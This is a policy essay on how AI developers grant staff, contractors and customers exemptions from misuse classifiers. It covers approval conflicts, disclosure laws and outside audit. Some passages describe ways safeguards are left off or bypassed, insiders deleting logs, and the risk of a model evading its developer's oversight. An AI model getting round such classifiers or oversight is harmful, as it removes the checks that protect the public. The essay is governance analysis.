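Staff also use stronger models, sometimes long before customers do. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) reports that Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public announcement. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic also has an internal model, Model 2, which appears to be more powerful than Mythos and which the company doesn't plan to release. A misused staff exemption could therefore do more damage than a misused customer exemption. Some employees may also be able to change the classifiers or delete the logs, which no customer can do. Getting the same assurance about those employees as about customers could require stricter rules for them.

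### An evaluator, an engineer and a contracted red-teamer

A biosecurity evaluator employed by a developer might put 200 dangerous questions to a helpful-only model and compare its answers with those of the version with safeguards. She would pass any test of whether her purpose was legitimate, but the rules for customers would be a poor way to supervise her, because a monitor that looks for dangerous biology would flag nearly everything she did. Anthropic's search similarly flagged 757 transcripts from its own teams.

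She could instead register her 200 questions before the test. The monitor would then ignore those and alert a reviewer to any others, so its alerts would be far more informative. Her access would end with the test, and someone from another team would read a sample of the transcripts. She would fill in fewer forms than a customer, but misuse would be easier to notice.

Suppose a product engineer joins a team whose shared account has had the classifiers off since a project that ended last year. He has passed the hiring process, uses a managed laptop and has an attentive manager, so the arguments from employment all apply to him. But he has no use for the exemption and may not know he has it. A thief who took over his account would get it too.

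He would fail the purpose test that customers face. He should also lose the exemption under equal assurance, because it adds risk and helps nobody. An expiry date would have ended it without any investigation. The controls Anthropic was building in August should help in cases like this if they cover ordinary conversations as well as agents. Anthropic already prevents something similar for customers by not letting administrators exempt the default workspace.

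Contracted red-teamers are the hardest case. They work for a vendor, perhaps for a few weeks, and their job is to ask the model for dangerous outputs. The developer didn't hire them, may not manage their laptops and doesn't see them at work. If it treats them as staff, it trusts them because of controls that nobody has applied to them. They should meet at least the requirements for outside users, including an identity check that the developer can verify itself, a named project and an end date.

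The access a contract red-teamer needs depends on the task. Someone trying to defeat the classifiers needs them on, while someone testing the model's own refusals needs them off. A developer that exempts every red-teamer by default gives some of them access that is useless for their work and valuable only for misuse. Logging matters most for this group, because the conversations are both the product the developer is paying for and the only record of what the contractor learned.

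### What developers must disclose about internal use

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, sets the clearest duties. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a framework that includes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. The public doesn't receive these summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law.

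The law mentions the risk that a model will evade its developer's oversight, but it doesn't specify whether the risks of internal use include misuse by a dishonest employee with access to a model without safeguards. A careful developer would address both risks. The law doesn't require developers to publish how many staff have the classifiers turned off, who approved these exemptions or how long they last.

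Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office, normally within 15 days. Most of the incidents the law defines involve actual harm, such as injury or death after someone gains unauthorised access to model weights. Anthropic's contractor failure probably wouldn't qualify, because the review found no harm and nobody took the weights.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Maheshwari and colleagues list it and SB 53 among the laws relevant to internal use. They argue that internal deployment creates risks that rules written for external deployment may miss.

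The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models mainly begin when a developer puts a model on the market. A model used only inside the company may therefore not be covered, although this is less clear if the company uses it to build products it sells. For models on the market, developers that sign the voluntary Code of Practice must also give the EU's AI Office a description of the versions in use and how their safeguards differ. That should include a helpful-only version if staff use one. The public gets at most a summary of the full description.

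Anthropic's voluntary commitments go further than these laws in some ways. The company shares the unredacted version of each Risk Report with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading. But its policy requires a Risk Report to include an unreleased model only if the model adds significantly to the risks from misaligned AI or automated research. The chance that staff will misuse a model to make a weapon doesn't trigger this requirement.

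The first Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the contractor gap was still open, did not include the feedback platforms as a source of risk. According to The Next Web, Anthropic corrected its assessment of the risk in February from very low to low in August. It also said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can request an outside review of these reports but hasn't done so.

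Anthropic says it disclosed the failure partly so that other developers would check for the same gap. A company that found one and did not report it might not clearly break any of these laws. The lack of similar reports from Anthropic's competitors is therefore poor evidence that they control their staff and contractors better.

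## Who approves exemptions and their conflicts of interest

The company that built a safeguard almost always decides who may use its model without that safeguard. It earns money from many of the applicants, employs others and competes with a few. How much these interests can distort its decisions depends partly on who sets the criteria, who decides each case, who hears appeals and who audits the results.

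### Who decides at present

Software makes some decisions, such as the identity check for Daybreak Blue, and OpenAI wants to automate more of them. Commercial incentives can still affect automated decisions, because people choose the rules the software applies. The companies' reviewers handle questions that need judgement, such as whether a redacted test report proves that a firm is competent. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published whether these reviewers belong to a safeguards team or a commercial one.

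Account representatives forward requests for OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program, but OpenAI doesn't specify who decides on them. Security firms that want to build OpenAI's cyber models into products for their customers apply to the Daybreak partner program. OpenAI reviews the applications and contacts firms whose work is a good fit.

The US government takes part in every review for Anthropic's Specialized Access and is helping to set up the company's access program for life scientists. Anthropic describes the reviews as a collaboration but doesn't name the agency or say whether the government can veto an applicant.

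Anthropic also has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out its safety framework. Under the current version, the officer proposes changes to the framework, interprets it, approves relevant deployment decisions and receives reports of violations. The officer also reviews major contracts for consistency with the framework, and these contracts might include a large exemption for a pharmaceutical company. Anthropic doesn't list individual exemptions among the officer's duties.

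| Power | Anthropic's cyber program | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's staff exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the criteria | Anthropic | OpenAI | Not disclosed |
| Decide a case | Anthropic, with the US government for Specialized Access | OpenAI, partly by automated checks | Not disclosed |
| Hear an appeal | No appeal described; applicants can reapply after seven days | Support staff can't override a decision; some applicants can retry | Not disclosed |
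| Audit decisions | No outside audit of individual approvals described | No outside audit of individual approvals described | A yearly outside review of the scaling policy's procedures, which may not cover exemptions |

Appeals are the weakest part of both customer programs. In August, OpenAI told applicants that Daybreak verification "does not support retries or appeals". By November, it let some of them try again. Anthropic's original cyber program had an appeal form, but its guide to the current one mentions only reapplying. The same company then applies the same criteria again, which doesn't help an applicant who thinks the first reviewer was biased.

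A complaint on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, shows how little a rejected applicant can do. A security researcher wrote that OpenAI had repeatedly rejected him even though its identity-checking contractor had verified him, while Anthropic had approved him instantly. He suspected a fault, partly because a colleague on his team had been accepted after trying several devices. An OpenAI representative replied that staff could neither override nor explain the result. The account is unverified, but an independent reviewer with access to both men's records could have quickly determined whether there was a fault.

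### When the applicant is a paying customer

Suppose a drug company spends $20 million a year with a developer and requests an exemption for 300 scientists. Its application is good, but nobody at the company monitors insider threats. If the reviewer refuses, the account manager will hear about it the same day. Approval would probably lead to no harm, since at the illustrative risk used earlier, 1 in 10,000 per user per year, 300 scientists would produce one case of misuse or lost control about every 33 years. Reviewers would therefore hear from customers unhappy about a refusal far more often than they would discover that an approval was a mistake.

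The developer also has a financial reason to be careful, since a disaster caused by an exempt customer would cost it far more than $20 million. That reason may have little effect on an employee whose bonus depends on this year's sales. Contracts can weaken it further by shifting some of the cost of a bad approval from the developer to the customer. OpenAI requires both its biology and cyber customers to cover some third-party claims, and its cyber contracts also remove the usual limits on liability.

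There is evidence that companies have a financial incentive to approve exemptions, but no published case in which revenue changed a decision. OpenAI's special access program for life scientists is open only to existing customers, through their account representatives. For Daybreak, OpenAI warns that "a commercial agreement or purchase alone does not guarantee access", which leaves open whether a purchase helps. The researcher who complained on the forum had offered to move to a more expensive OpenAI plan if he was approved, so the prospect of a sale apparently made no difference in his case. Comparing approval rates for large and small customers with similar applications would be a better test, but neither company has published such a comparison.

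### When a manager needs the results

The conflict inside a developer is easier to overlook because nobody pays for the exemption. Suppose a research manager must deliver safety test results by Friday so a model can launch on Monday. An evaluator on her team asks her to turn off the biology classifiers. He has a good reason, and refusing would delay her own work. The fastest solution is to turn them off for the team's shared account with no end date. If the rules require a second signature, she can get one from a colleague with the same deadline.

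No published case shows a manager approving an improper exemption for this reason. A wrong setting caused Anthropic's contractor failure. But there is some evidence of the underlying pressure. In 2024 The Washington Post reported, citing employees, that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners.

Senior staff can have the same conflict. In October 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan its Responsible Scaling Officer. He was also a co-founder and chief science officer, so he had an interest in the progress of research whose risks he had to judge. Anthropic partly addresses this by letting staff send complaints to an executive who doesn't report to the officer. If a complaint concerns the officer, at least one board member must receive it.

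### When the applicant is a competitor or a critic

Developers have restricted competitors' access to ordinary models. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced Windsurf's direct access to Claude when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, which makes coding software. Kaplan told TechCrunch that it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also cited limited computing capacity. Anthropic was free to choose its customers, and the decision had nothing to do with misuse classifiers. But a company willing to openly restrict access for a competitor's future subsidiary could also reject a competitor from a trusted-access program and attribute the decision to risk.

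Anthropic had given three competing AI developers, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, access to its restricted model Mythos by June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). But all three have invested in Anthropic or agreed to do so, and they supply it with cloud services or chips, so their access is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a competitor without such ties.

Security companies are more likely than AI developers to need an exemption from a competitor. For example, a start-up whose product competes with Codex Security or Claude Security may need one from a company that wants the same customers. OpenAI's partner page features 20 firms, so it does let outside companies build on its cyber models, but it doesn't publish which applicants it turned down.

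The clearest example involving a critic comes from image generation. In *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024), Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen described getting the image generator Midjourney to produce near-copies of film scenes, and reported that Midjourney banned Southen while he was investigating. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, warns that fear of losing an account discourages independent researchers from testing AI systems, and that companies can favour sympathetic researchers when choosing who gets special access. Neither work concerns exemptions from biology or cyber classifiers, and no published case shows a developer refusing such an exemption because the applicant had criticised it.

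A developer's control over exemptions may put its critics at more risk than ordinary users. Someone who wants to show that a developer's vetting is poor may need that developer's approval to test it, which the developer can withdraw at its sole discretion. If the developer refused on security grounds, it would be hard to tell whether it was retaliating unless someone outside the company could read the file.

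### What biosafety committees and second approvers achieve

American institutions that receive money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for work with recombinant DNA must have an institutional biosafety committee. The committee reviews planned experiments and can require changes or refuse approval. It must have at least five members, including at least two with no other connection to the institution. Members can't take part in reviewing a project that they work on, expect to work on or have a direct financial interest in, although they can answer the committee's questions about it.

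A similar recusal rule would stop the research manager from approving her evaluator's exemption if she was working on the same tests. It would be less useful against the conflict over revenue, because the company would still have a financial interest in the customer whichever employees stepped aside. Two outside members could object to a doubtful approval, though three employees could still outvote them.

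It is hard to measure how well these committees work, because every institution with the relevant funding has one, which leaves little to compare them with. Much of the evidence concerns whether they do their job at all. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, an advocacy group opposed to biological weapons, asked hundreds of committees for their minutes. It reported in *Mandate for Failure* that many couldn't produce useful records and that some had apparently never met. The survey is old and comes from a campaigning organisation, but for most of the committees' history outsiders had to request minutes, because NIH only began requiring institutions to publish new ones in June 2025.

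In 2009, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office ran a more direct test on the ethics boards that review medical research. They invented a surgical gel and a company to make it, then submitted a proposed human trial to three commercial boards. Two rejected it, and one approved it unanimously. Three boards are too few to estimate an error rate, but the test shows that when applicants choose and pay their reviewers, a dishonest applicant can succeed by finding one lenient board. AI developers could test their own approval processes the same way.

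People can also bypass an approval body. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve deployments of OpenAI's most capable models. In 2024 The New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its search engine in India before the board had reviewed the tests. Microsoft first denied the report and later confirmed it. A board can prevent this only if the software blocks anyone from releasing the model or lifting the classifiers without the board's approval.

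Security teams often use two-person approval, in which the system won't act until a second person agrees, as with access to Anthropic's model weights. Suppose each approver would miss 20% of improper requests. If they judge independently, both will miss only 4%. If the second approver copies the first approver's decision half the time and judges independently the other half, both will miss 12% (half of 20% plus half of 4%). Two approvals from the same team may therefore provide much less protection than two independent ones.

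Evidence from hospitals supports caution about two-person approval. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies of nurses checking each other's work and found insufficient evidence that double checks led to fewer errors than single checks. Those nurses were trying to avoid honest mistakes, but a second approver must also guard against a dishonest colleague. Two-person approval is probably more useful against deliberate misuse than these studies suggest, because a dishonest approver would need an accomplice, provided that the second person understands the request and has no stake in its outcome.

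### Options for more independent approval

A developer could create an internal office that decides exemptions and reports to the board rather than to the sales or research department. Its staff would understand the models, have access to the logs and be able to act within minutes if an account was stolen. They could also review customers and employees under the same rules. The main objection is that they would still work for the developer and probably own shares in it. Few people in such an office could meet the standard Anthropic has set for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, which bars reviewers and their superiors from having a financial interest in Anthropic or a close personal relationship with anyone who works there.

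An outside panel could address the developer's conflict of interest. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let independent bodies such as universities help decide which researchers get protected access. Anthropic thinks third parties should ultimately judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. But a panel that decided every case would be slow, and applicants would have to show it their unpublished research or clients' names. Its members might also know less than the developer about what the model can do.

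The panel could avoid much of this delay by hearing appeals and auditing a sample of approvals, while the developer still decided each case first. In the earlier invented example, 10,000 applications produced about 509 rejections. If every rejected applicant appealed and the panel also read 2% of the approvals, it would have about 700 cases a year. At two hours each, these would take 1,400 hours, less than one full-time job. The panel would use the sample to check whether the developer followed its criteria and treated large customers like small ones. The sample would have only a 2% chance of including the single malicious member in that example.

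**Government licensing would bring information and legal powers that no company has.** Intelligence agencies may know that an apparently civilian laboratory works for a foreign army. A government can also punish someone for lying on an application, while a developer can only end the contract and sue. If every developer had to check for a licence, an applicant who was refused one couldn't get access from another developer instead.

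A government could use exemptions to reward companies it likes. The first organisations that the Trump administration allowed to use Mythos 5 again after the June suspension included many Fortune 500 companies, according to an unnamed source in GDN Online's *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 cleared for limited critical infrastructure use*. This doesn't show favouritism, because large companies operate much of the country's critical infrastructure, but outsiders can't rule it out without published criteria.

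Government licensing of users would also create a conflict of interest, because the government is itself a customer. The National Security Agency (NSA) got Mythos through Glasswing, and OpenAI has separate terms for government users that prohibit using the access for offensive operations. An administration would then be deciding on applications from its own agencies, some of which conduct such operations.

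Delay can harm the government too. GovCon Wire, citing the news site Nextgov/FCW, reported that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 because of the administration's own export-control order. A small security firm accidentally cut off in the same way could wait much longer for a correction because it has fewer connections in government.

Foreign researchers would probably suffer most under government licensing. GDN Online says the administration's approach is strict because of concern about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet the June order applied to every foreign national. Even without government licensing, a user complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, that limiting access to selected institutions would hurt scientists in Brazil and other countries where equipment and software are already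 harder to get. A US agency would find it harder to check a Brazilian university than an American one, and would have less reason to try. It could help if governments agreed to vouch for their own laboratories, but researchers whose governments had no agreement would still be left out.

The current US arrangement is more limited than licensing. An executive order signed in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for the government to review advanced models up to 30 days before public release, Greg Otto reported in CyberScoop. The government would review the model itself, so the framework wouldn't determine which users get an exemption.

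Developers could instead vet applicants together. A laboratory would apply once, someone banned for serious misuse couldn't start again at another company, and no single developer could admit a customer just to win its business. But a mistaken decision would then apply at every developer. The researcher on OpenAI's forum could still work with Claude after OpenAI rejected him, whereas a shared decision might have shut him out of both. Competitors that jointly decide who may buy their products could also face antitrust claims. It would be safer for developers to share confirmed facts, such as an applicant's identity, certifications and proven violations, and decide separately.

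### What outside oversight would reach

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers for any review it requests. The reviewers receive an almost unredacted report and can publish their criticism, but Anthropic doesn't promise them access to individual exemption applications or exempt users' logs. The trustees can therefore have exemptions reviewed only as far as a report discusses them. They could request a review of just the part of the August report about the contractors, since Anthropic allows reviews of single sections.

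Anthropic also plans to commission a yearly outside review of whether it followed the main procedures in its scaling policy, but the review will not assess results. Because the February rewrite removed the trusted-users criterion, the reviewers would have no specific procedure to check Anthropic's exemption decisions against.

Illinois will require outside audits of large AI developers from 2028. If a published safety framework contains no detailed rules for exemptions, auditors who compare the developer's conduct with it could confirm that the company had broken none of its promises even if one manager had approved every exemption on her own team. The audits would be far more useful if developers first wrote down who may approve an exemption, for how long and on what evidence.

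The pledges of September 2026 could allow more outside scrutiny of exemptions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to this without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator who could see every account with its classifiers off, and who approved each one, might have noticed the 50,000 contractors long before Anthropic did. Neither pledge includes access to that information. Evaluators may also need exemptions to test the models, in which case the company they are evaluating would decide how much they could do.

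Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as a plan for companies to "self-police". The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. If the signatories choose the auditors and decide what the auditors may examine, outsiders will scrutinize exemptions only where the companies allow it.
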